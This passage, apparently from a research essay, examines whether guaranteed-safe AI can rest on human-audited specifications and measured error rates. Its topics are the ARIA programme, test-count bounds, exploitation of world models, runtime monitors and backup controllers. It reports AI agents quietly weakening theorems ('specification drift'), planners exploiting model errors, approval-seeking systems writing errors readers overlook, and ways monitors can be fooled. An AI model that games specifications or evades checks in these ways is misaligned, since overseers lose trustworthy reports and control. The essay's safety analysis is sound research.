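Finding a specification that is too weak requires a different method. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly changes the program and then runs the verifier again. If a sorting program still passes after being changed to return zeros, the specification is too weak. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover IronFleet's missing requirement in three different functions. A person must also pick the functions and decide whether each change that passes is harmful, since a faster version of the same program would pass as well.

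### How often formal statements miss their meaning

People and AI systems now produce many formal statements. Several groups have checked such statements and found errors often enough to matter, even in collections that experts prepared carefully.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal. People translated them into Lean, and other people reviewed the translations. The team then ran three audits with the AI models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and checked the findings by hand. In 32 cases the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. In 7 cases the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In the other 11 cases, or 22 per cent, the team had made a mistake in the translation. Nobody has found further mistakes since the release. By 2 October,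 automated systems and their users had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, so stating the theorems correctly was a substantial part of the difficulty.

The same paper reports that maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, have accepted 511 corrections of faulty translations, about one for every seven statements. This ratio is not exactly an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and many errors may remain.

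*AuXSpec* (2026) gives the most careful count of errors in program specifications. It trains a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications and tests it on 300 problems. One of the project's researchers, who had experience with Lean, read all 300 without help from any model and found errors in 21. An attempted proof exposed an error in one more, bringing the rate to 7.3 per cent. The rate was higher for easy problems (9.7 per cent) than for hard ones (5.5 per cent), perhaps because people took less care with the easy ones.

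Each of these problems has two versions of the condition that a correct result must meet, one for proofs and one that a computer can run. The reviewer found no case in which the two accept different outputs, even where the condition was wrong, so comparing them didn't reveal the errors. Of the 14 problems with errors in the specification itself, only 3 were caught by both the human review and the attempts at proof. Reading and proving evidently catch different mistakes, and both may have missed others.

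An error rate of about 5 per cent matters more when a system relies on many specifications. Suppose a system depends on 100 of them, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and readers catch nine errors in ten. Each specification then has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing an uncaught error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 specifications are right is about 61 per cent. If readers catch only half the errors, it is about 8 per cent.

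Some errors in AI-written specifications are easy to find without a human reader. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 faulty sets of postconditions, which are statements about what must be true after a program runs, written by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. In 54 per cent of them, the main cause was misuse of the specification language, which made the statements fail to compile or contradict correct runs of the program. But the sample includes only statements that failed, so it excludes errors like the one in the sorting rule, where the statement holds for every correct program but also for some incorrect ones.

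*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) presents case studies in which AI agents translated numerical software into Lean and proved things about it. The agents sometimes changed the numerical meaning of the problem without saying so, added unjustified assumptions or weakened the theorem, which the paper calls specification drift. An agent told to produce a proof can avoid a hard one by proving something else. The largest improvement came when experts specified the intended meaning and the assumptions in advance. Compiler messages helped mainly with syntax, finding theorems and similar local problems. The agents were effective at proving things within a structure that experts had designed but unreliable at designing it, and experts still had to check the translated statements.

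### How well readers catch the errors

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) is the closest study of ordinary readers. Participants saw a function and a postcondition written by a language model and judged whether the postcondition was correct. After a large quantitative evaluation, the researchers chose a few functions and recorded ten participants thinking aloud about five examples each. The quantitative results for three of these functions were as follows.

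| Function | Correct postconditions that participants recognised | Incorrect postconditions that participants recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92.3% | 10.0% | 51% |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 17.6% | 47% |
| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 82.4% | 50% |

Each average is the mean of the other two columns. Someone who tossed a coin for every postcondition would average 50 per cent, and so would someone who always answered "correct". Participants accepted nearly everything for `common` and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`, so their answers depended much more on the function than on whether the postcondition was right. The researchers chose these functions to cover a range of difficulty, based on participants' performance, so the typical function may well be less extreme.

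The recordings suggest one reason. In 31 of the 50 cases, participants read the English description of the function first, then used the code to confirm their understanding. Someone who expects the formula to match the description will probably conclude that it does. People who read this way are especially likely to miss omissions, because there is no incorrect line to notice.

These were programmers judging short statements, not specialists with months to spend, but specialists struggle too. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), which surveyed engineers at Bosch, reports that they find it hard to understand why a set of formal specifications is inconsistent. One of them, a verification expert, pointed out that you often can't tell from the specification alone whether the fault is in the specification or in the model of the system. Someone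 reading a guaranteed-safe specification for a car would face the same difficulty with a much larger model.

AI models can also read specifications, and the audits of the *Annals* theorems caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested two models more systematically on pairs of informal and formal statements. Both found most of the errors but raised many false alarms. They were good at noticing explicit discrepancies, such as a definition that differs between the two versions. They were much less reliable at judging whether the Lean version preserves the mathematical intention, which is the judgement people most need help with.

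False alarms take up experts' time more than they reduce safety. For example, if 70 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and a model flags 65 of those along with 250 correct ones, an expert reads 315 statements instead of 1,000. Five errors get through, plus any that the expert wrongly clears. Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been justified, since many of the labels came from errors the community had already reported, and a model could have found one that nobody had noticed.

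The evidence supports checking specifications with several different methods rather than treating a readable specification as already checked. Human review, attempted proofs and AI audits each caught errors that another method had missed. The *Annals* dataset seems to have reached a good state only after people had reviewed it, models had audited it and people had reviewed the audits.

### ARIA's change of course

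The British agency ARIA has committed £59 million to making this work in its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally planned to spend £18 million of that on a non-profit organisation that would develop specialised machine learning for a gatekeeper, but cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, so general models would soon have most of the skills he had meant to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the applicants. ARIA put the money into the tools for modelling and verification instead.

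The programme also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems such as energy networks. According to its page, it did so because one of its founding hypotheses had turned out to be false. The programme had supposed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that a gatekeeper would then be a safer way to offer it. Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

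In May 2026 a new thesis by Ammann replaced Dalrymple's. Ammann expects international agreement on gatekeepers to come later than the programme had hoped, and aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including one to contain AI agents and another to protect code on Android devices.

Ammann is frank about where this leaves the people involved. As AI agents produce more code and proofs, she writes, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to understand and audit these carefully. One part of the programme is about tools for doing so. Among other things, the tools should help people to:

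- state their goals, including knowledge they have never put into words;
- move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text;
- find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification;
- trace where a particular choice came from;
- notice, while a system is running, that observations no longer fit the model.

The aim is that a small team can reliably audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

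Tools that produce counterexamples could improve the results for human readers a good deal, because a concrete case is much easier to read than a general rule. Few people will see what is missing from the two-line sorting rule by reading it, but almost everyone will object if a tool shows that it allows 3, 1, 2 to become 0, 0, 0. The method should work well for software, where a computer can search the possible inputs and outputs.

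Such a tool helps less with a world model, because it can only present cases that the model can express. If a model of braking has no variable for ice, no counterexample will have ice in it. A language model could suggest ice from its general knowledge, but then the reader depends on what it happens to suggest. An AI system that chooses which edge cases to show also influences what the reader approves. Ammann includes a version of this problem among her open questions. She asks how much help people can get from AI agents without trusting them blindly, and says the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

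The move to cybersecurity makes the specifications easier to read, since engineers can define terms such as "memory" and "permission" exactly. It also offers a good test of the auditing. The programme page of Dalrymple's former team describes a call, opened in September 2026, for software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central group of attackers, who don't have to accept the assumptions, tries to break each verified system. However, the programme will now produce less evidence about models of roads, bodies and crowds, where the case for checking specifications by reading them is weakest. Ammann still lists such fields as later goals, but the programme ends in late 2027.

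### What would settle it

An experiment on reading specifications must distinguish understanding from familiarity. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans one that compares Lean with another formal language. Someone who did not write the specifications drafts the questions from the plain-English intention. To catch readers who answer from memory, some questions have no answer in the specification, and one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause. A third version in ordinary mathematical notation is meant to show how much depends on the reader's habits. The researchers have not yet run the experiment, which would measure comprehension more than the ability to find faults.

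Researchers would have to go further to decide whether the chain of trust can end with a reader. They could take specifications of realistic length, plant errors like those in IronFleet and Chapar, and leave out facts about the world. The readers should be the people who would actually sign off such specifications, and half of them should have auditing tools. The most important measurements are the share of planted omissions that each reader misses and how often different readers miss the same ones. Two readers who each miss 10 per cent will together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but the full 10 per cent if they miss exactly the same ones.

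Some of the specifications should also come from an AI system rewarded for getting its drafts approved, because such a system may learn to write errors that readers overlook.

However, researchers can plant only errors they can think of, and the alarm at Thule came from one nobody had thought of. The experiment should therefore be paired with evidence from real use. ARIA's programme could supply this if the attackers recorded, for every successful attack, whether the fault lay in a line that readers had approved, in something missing from the specification, or outside the specification. If many serious attempts exposed few faults of the first two kinds, that would be good evidence that people can audit specifications for software. If most successful attacks exploited something missing from the specification, the auditing tools would not have solved the problem, even for systems in which every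 term has an exact definition.

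## Can a measured error rate replace inspection?

Engineers can measure how often a learned component makes mistakes even if they can't interpret how it works. Pilots trust an altimeter without inspecting its parts because mechanics regularly check it against a reference and find it is almost never far off. A learned world model or detector might be trusted for the same reason, and the chain would then end at a measured error rate instead of human inspection. Whether this works depends on how many tests are needed to measure the error rate, and on whether that rate stays the same once a planner searches for actions the component approves.

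### How many tests a guarantee needs

Suppose a world model predicts what will happen around a car at the next moment. Engineers compare 30,000 of its predictions with what really happened and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 in 10,000, the probability of such a clean record would be

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

and at any higher rate the probability would be lower. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. In general, $N$ independent tests without an error give an upper bound of about $3/N$.

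Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$ to estimate the assurance that a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step and $n$ is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the assurance is about 37 per cent over 10,000 steps, which a car making ten decisions per second takes in about 17 minutes. To raise it to 99 per cent for those 17 minutes, engineers need an error rate of about 1 in a million, which requires about 3 million error-free tests to establish.

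| Steps | Driving time | Error rate per step for 99% assurance | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra tests. To be 99.9 per cent confident of an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need 69,000 error-free tests, compared with 30,000 for 95 per cent confidence. A single error raises the number needed for 95 per cent confidence to about 47,000. The length of operation matters more, because the number of tests needed grows in proportion to it.

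The engineers could also test whole drives instead of the world model. If 300 drives of 17 minutes pass without an accident, the accident rate is at most about 1 per cent per drive, with 95 per cent confidence. But 300 drives of 10,000 steps are 3 million steps, so this takes as much testing as the world model would. The result also applies only to the policy that was tested. Testing a world model is more useful if the evidence carries over to the next policy, but it is doubtful that it does.

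### What the numbers assume

The bound of $3/N$ applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (By the arithmetic above, "probably" means about 63 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent would take 3 million miles.) They point out that this may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They also expect powerful AI systems to create unprecedented situations, so they advise assuming that conditions will change.

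The tests also have to be independent. Successive frames from a car's camera look nearly alike, so 30,000 frames from 30 drives contain much less information than 30,000 frames that each come from a different drive.

The formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$ requires even more, because the bound $\epsilon$ has to hold at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. A test record gives only an average. Suppose a driving model is always wrong on ice and always right elsewhere. If 1 in 10,000 test situations involved ice, its measured error rate is 1 in 10,000. But when the car turns onto a frozen road, the model is wrong at every step, and the 37 per cent figure no longer applies.

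Conformal prediction is a popular way to get error limits for learned components without knowing how they work. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys its uses in autonomous systems. Engineers record the size of a model's errors on cases kept out of training and use one of the largest as a limit for the next case. With 999 recorded cases, the probability that the next error exceeds every recorded error is at most 1 in 1,000. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable.

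*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to robots that plan from camera images with a learned world model. It divides the acceptable probability of failure equally among the steps of a plan. For a 20-step plan with a 5 per cent chance of failure, each step gets 0.25 per cent, and the method needs at least 399 recorded transitions. For a 10,000-step plan with a 1 per cent chance of failure, it needs about a million. With fewer transitions, the formula returns an infinite error limit, so the planner can't certify anything.

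Their guarantee assumes that the errors the robot meets while following its plans are exchangeable with the recorded ones. To support this, they record transitions from random runs with varied starting points and goals, and they keep the planner inside the region that contains most of the recorded data. These precautions are sensible, but the planner uses the model to choose its actions and the recorded transitions were not chosen that way, so the errors may still not be exchangeable.

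### What search does to an error rate

Some robots already have a learned check with a measured error rate. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handles a bottle, and a policy proposes its movements in short sequences. A world model predicts the probability of a spill for each sequence, and a fallback controller takes over if that probability is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, so the probability that the check accepts a sequence that causes a spill is at most $\alpha$ if the runs are exchangeable.

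Suppose a check of this kind wrongly passes 1 harmful plan in 1,000. If a planner submits a single harmful plan, the check almost certainly stops it. If the planner submits 1,000 independent harmful plans, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If a check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each harmful plan, the probability that it passes at least one reaches 95 per cent after 3,000 harmful plans. The measured error rate is still correct, but the planner has had more attempts. To keep the probability below 1 per cent for 1,000 harmful plans, the check may pass at most about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that takes 300,000 error-free tests on harmful plans. Nath and colleagues could produce such examples because they worked with simulated scenes and a known rule for what counts as a violation. Nobody has a generator of realistic harmful plans for a system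 that gives medical advice.

The figure of 63 per cent depends on the plans being independent, which they rarely are in a real search. If the plans are small variations on one idea, the check will probably reject them all for the same reason, and 63 per cent is too high. If the planner uses each refusal to choose its next plan, 63 per cent is too low. Training a policy against a check does this, because it adjusts the policy towards whatever the check accepted.

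Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the number of complaints from patients may follow real harm closely as long as nobody tries to reduce it. A system that has to reduce complaints may also do so by making the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when a system with strong planning abilities tries to satisfy it.

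They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. This removes part of the pressure, but if the easiest way to reach the required score depends on an error in the specification, the system can satisfy it completely and still do harm.

Some kinds of selection do little damage. If developers run 1,000 versions of a detector through the same tests and keep one that made no errors, they need about 99,000 tests instead of 30,000 to be equally sure of its error rate. The proof for the stop-sign rule also still holds when developers search among driving networks, because its bound already counts every missed sign as a failure. The proof stops being reliable if the driving network can affect which images the camera takes, for example by approaching signs from odd angles. The danger is greatest when the search chooses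 the situations in which the component has to be right, as with the vault and the screen in front of its camera.

Whether errors are random or repeated also matters. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse policies trained entirely on sequences generated by a learned model and scored by a learned reward model. They show that random noise in the scores doesn't bias training if it averages zero. It only adds variance, which shrinks as the number of generated sequences grows. A trained network's mistakes usually aren't random in this way, because the network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, so a policy that finds a mistake can return to it.

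### Policies that exploit learned models

Roboticists knew by the 1990s that a controller that works well in simulation may fail on a real robot. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers in 2018 described policies as "exploiting" the regions where a learned model had little data. The term "model exploitation" became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019.

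*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) explains the effect with a maze. The shortest real path to the goal takes seven steps. A learned model of the maze wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through one of the walls and reach the goal in three steps. A planner that looks for the fastest path in the model will choose the one through the wall.

In one set of experiments, models of simulated mazes trained on only 500 recorded moves predicted 84 to 88 per cent of moves correctly, depending on the size of the maze. The models were then corrected using comparisons, in which a judge saw two predicted paths and picked the more physically realistic one. Most of the comparisons came from places where several versions of the model disagreed. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy was between 94 and 97 per cent. The wording of the question matters because a judge who picks the path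 that solves the maze better may choose one that goes through a wall, and training on that answer would strengthen the error. The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true rules of the maze, so it is still unknown how well people would do.

A model with 95 per cent accuracy can still leave a planner errors to exploit. In a maze with 100 open squares and four possible moves from each, 20 of the 400 predictions would be wrong, and a planner needs only one that wrongly lets it through a wall in a useful place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how often the models were wrong, not how often a planner exploited the errors. Their repair removed many exploitable errors, but we can't tell from the experiment how many of the remaining ones a thorough search would find.

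They also count a robotaxi accident as model exploitation. The car failed to represent a pedestrian trapped under it and drove on, dragging the person. This seems closer to an ordinary modelling error, since no search had picked out that situation, but it does show how serious a single wrong prediction can be.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when policies can vary continuously, a world model must rank all policies exactly as reality does, rate them all as equal, or get some pair in the wrong order. A useful model therefore cannot simply be vaguer than reality, rating some unequal policies as equal but never putting a worse one above a better one. The result still holds if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, and the same theorem covers reward models. When there are only finitely many policies, a harmless substitute for the true reward always exists, apart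 from a few degenerate cases, but the paper found no such assurance for world models.

The theorem counts even the smallest reversal and applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions. It shows that exploitable errors exist, but not that every planner will find a dangerous one. *Dream-MPC* (2026), for example, reports that when a controller had to swing up a simulated double pendulum, its predicted returns differed only slightly from those it achieved, in three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and to replanning at every step. The result covers a single task, on which the model was accurate.

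### A learned camera in a control loop

A world model's errors matter because of their effect on the whole system over time, so the best way to measure them is to run the system. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, did this for controllers that steer by camera images. They trained a network to generate the image the camera would produce in a given physical state, and replaced the camera with it. A verifier could then compute every state the system with the generated images might reach in 20 steps.

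The experiments covered four tasks: a car braking behind a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA, and three standard control problems with a pole on a cart, a car in a valley and a pendulum. In each task, the system ran from 20 starting points, once with the camera and once with the network. On the three control problems, the two paths differed by an average of 0.07 to 0.8 per cent of the range of the state variables. On the braking task, the difference was 4.45 per cent. If the distance to the other vehicle ranges over 8 metres, that is about 36 centimetres, which matters if the proof leaves the car only half a metre to spare.

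These figures measure the gap but don't set an upper limit on it. If engineers took the largest difference among the 20 starting points as their limit, the calculation for clean tests would let them be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 14 per cent of starting points exceed it. The camera in the comparison was also simulated, and for the braking car Geng and colleagues used the recorded frame with the nearest distance. Their certificates are sound for the system with the drawn images. Whether they apply to a car on a road depends on how closely the drawn images match the simulator and how closely the simulator matches the road.

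The small differences also depend on the controller. Geng and colleagues trained the network partly to generate images that make the controller react as it does to real ones. On the valley task, this cut the difference from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent. When they gave this goal far more weight, the images became much less accurate but the paths stayed close, because the network had learned to reproduce the controller's reactions rather than the camera's images. Engineers who replace the controller would therefore have to measure the difference again.

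Earlier networks for this purpose also took a random input, so that one state could produce many images. Geng and colleagues removed it because it has no physical meaning and forces the verifier to consider far more images than the camera ever produces. With the random input, the verifier's margins were between 1.9 and 69 times wider. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) objects that a network with one image per state leaves out the variation in the environment, and that this variation makes verification from images hard. The objection seems right for a road, where the same distance to the same vehicle looks different in rain, at night and with the sun behind it. Part of the precision that Geng and colleagues gained comes from leaving this variation out of the proof.

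### Monitors and backup controllers

If testing beforehand can't cover every situation, a run-time monitor can switch to a backup system when observations differ from the world model's predictions. The monitor doesn't need a list of the situations the model gets wrong, so it can catch errors that nobody thought to test for.

A monitor still depends on the error becoming visible before the damage is done. A car at 15 metres per second may stop within 22.5 metres on a dry road but need five times that distance on ice. If the monitor notices the weak braking only after the driver's network has approached an obstacle at full speed, the warning comes too late. Engineers also have to set the monitor's threshold. If it raises a false alarm at 1 step in 10,000, with about ten steps per second, the car goes into its safe mode every 17 minutes on average, and its owner will want to switch the monitor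 off. The monitor also receives only what the sensors report, so a thief could fool it by placing a screen that shows the predicted picture in front of a vault's camera.

The backup system raises its own question of trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two schools. One puts the effort into verifying the backup controller, the monitor and the switch in advance. The other makes no assumptions about the backup controller and checks its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, belong to the second school. Their design has three parts:

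- an advanced controller, which may be a neural network and proposes the next command;
- a baseline controller, which may also be a network and extends this command into a full plan that ends in a safe state;
- a decision module, which stores one plan that it has already checked and accepts a new plan only if that is safe as well.

Suppose the car from the last example is driving towards an obstacle 25 metres ahead, and the decision module has stored the plan "brake until the car stops". The advanced controller proposes to keep going for another tenth of a second, which takes 1.5 metres. Braking would then take 22.5 metres, making 24 in total, so the module accepts the new plan. The obstacle is now 23.5 metres away. The advanced controller again proposes to keep going, but this would need 24 metres, so the module rejects the proposal and carries out the stored plan, which needs only 22.5.

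Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, because every command comes from a stored plan that is safe at the start and that the module replaces only with another safe one. If a controller crashes or the check takes too long, the module keeps following the stored plan. In one case study, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the decision module all the aircraft crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart.

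This removes two opaque networks from the trusted base, which is a real achievement. The base still includes the decision module, the measurement of the current state, the safety of the initial plan, and the model of how the system responds to commands. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model too burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one too. That is reasonable for aircraft, whose equations engineers know well. If the model is a trained network, the selection problem returns, but in a smaller component. If the network overestimates braking on wet leaves, the decision module will accept plans there that it should reject, and an advanced controller trained with the module in place may learn to drive faster on leaves.

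### Short horizons

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the black-box design partly because it shortens the predictions that people need to trust. The advanced controller only has to keep the system in a region from which the backup can recover, and the verifier can check this over as little as two time steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for whole deployments, in which an AI system would operate for a limited period and then shut down or go into a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again.

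Errors grow with the length of a prediction. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a compromise from Janner and colleagues (2019), which generates only short sequences and starts each from a real recorded state. It warns that longer sequences expose the policy to compounding errors, and it recommends judging policies by independent physical tests as well as by the model's predicted returns.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead planning is safe. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event after one step, in any state and for any action. Let $t$ be the size of misjudgement that the designer will tolerate, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The model then never confidently reverses two policies by more than $t$ as long as the planner's effective horizon is at most

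$$H = \frac{(1+t) + \sqrt{(1-t)^2 + 4t/d}}{2}$$

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps that count. A planner that values each step 1 per cent less than the one before has an effective horizon of 100 steps. For $d = 0.0001$ and $t = 1$, the safe horizon is 101 steps, or about ten seconds of driving. A model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 1,001 steps. The paper proves that the bound can't be improved in general. But $d$ is a maximum over all states and actions, and an error rate from a test record is an average, so the engineers can't simply use their measured rate as $d$.

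The risk of error also still adds up over many short plans. A car that plans two steps ahead and starts afresh from new observations doesn't accumulate errors from one plan to the next, but it still makes 10,000 plans in 17 minutes, and the model can be wrong in each. If the probability of a dangerous error is 1 in 10,000 for each plan, the assurance for the whole drive is again 37 per cent. Short horizons help because short predictions are easier, so the error rate per plan should be much lower.

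A short horizon works only if the state at its end is safe, such as a car stopped at the side of the road. A system that recommends medicines may have no such state, because a two-day check can succeed when a harm that will appear a year later has already begun.

### Measured abstraction error

Engineers can also attach an error estimate to the world model. The abstraction error of a simplified model measures how far its transitions and rewards differ from those of the real system. If this error is small enough everywhere, a proof about the model carries over to the real system with a known loss. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reports that researchers can now learn world models together with such a measure, but that current estimators are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored set of states.

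Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut where it expects a higher reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. The error estimate from the corridor is correct, but it doesn't apply to the shortcut. Delgrange wants the agent to update its error estimates as it collects data, and the verifier to treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. He presents this as a research programme, not a finished method.

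If an error bound held at every point, the planner's search couldn't find a place where it fails. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives such a bound, with a stated confidence, on the gap between a simulator and the real system. It combines measurements at sample points with a limit on how fast the gap can change between them. Suppose engineers compare predicted and real braking distances at every whole number of metres per second and find a gap of at most 0.3 metres each time. If the gap can't change by more than 0.4 metres for each metre per second of speed, it is at most 0.5 metres at every speed in the range, because no speed is more than half a metre per second from a sample.

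The engineers can reduce the 0.5 by taking more samples, but they can't prove the 0.4 that way, because the gap could jump between any finite set of samples. The physics of braking gives good reasons to expect the gap to change smoothly with speed, but not with position on a winter road, where dry asphalt can turn to ice within a few centimetres. The measurement can therefore replace inspection of the network, but a person who understands roads has to judge the limit on the rate of change, because that limit is an assumption about the road.

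Developers can avoid part of the difficulty by fixing the policy before they measure anything. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) starts with a given policy and calibrates error limits for its predicted paths. It then samples starting points to estimate how often those paths, widened by the error limits, avoid danger. If developers collect the data by running that policy after training ends, training cannot have favored a policy that exploits errors in the measurement. The result covers only that policy in that environment, so developers need fresh data after a change to either.

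Vision-based systems often move to new environments. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) examines how well a guarantee for one environment holds in another, given recorded runs from the new environment and a prior belief about which models are plausible there. The prior matters little when there are many recorded runs, but when there are few, the answer depends largely on the prior, which somebody has to choose before the vehicle has driven much in the new environment.
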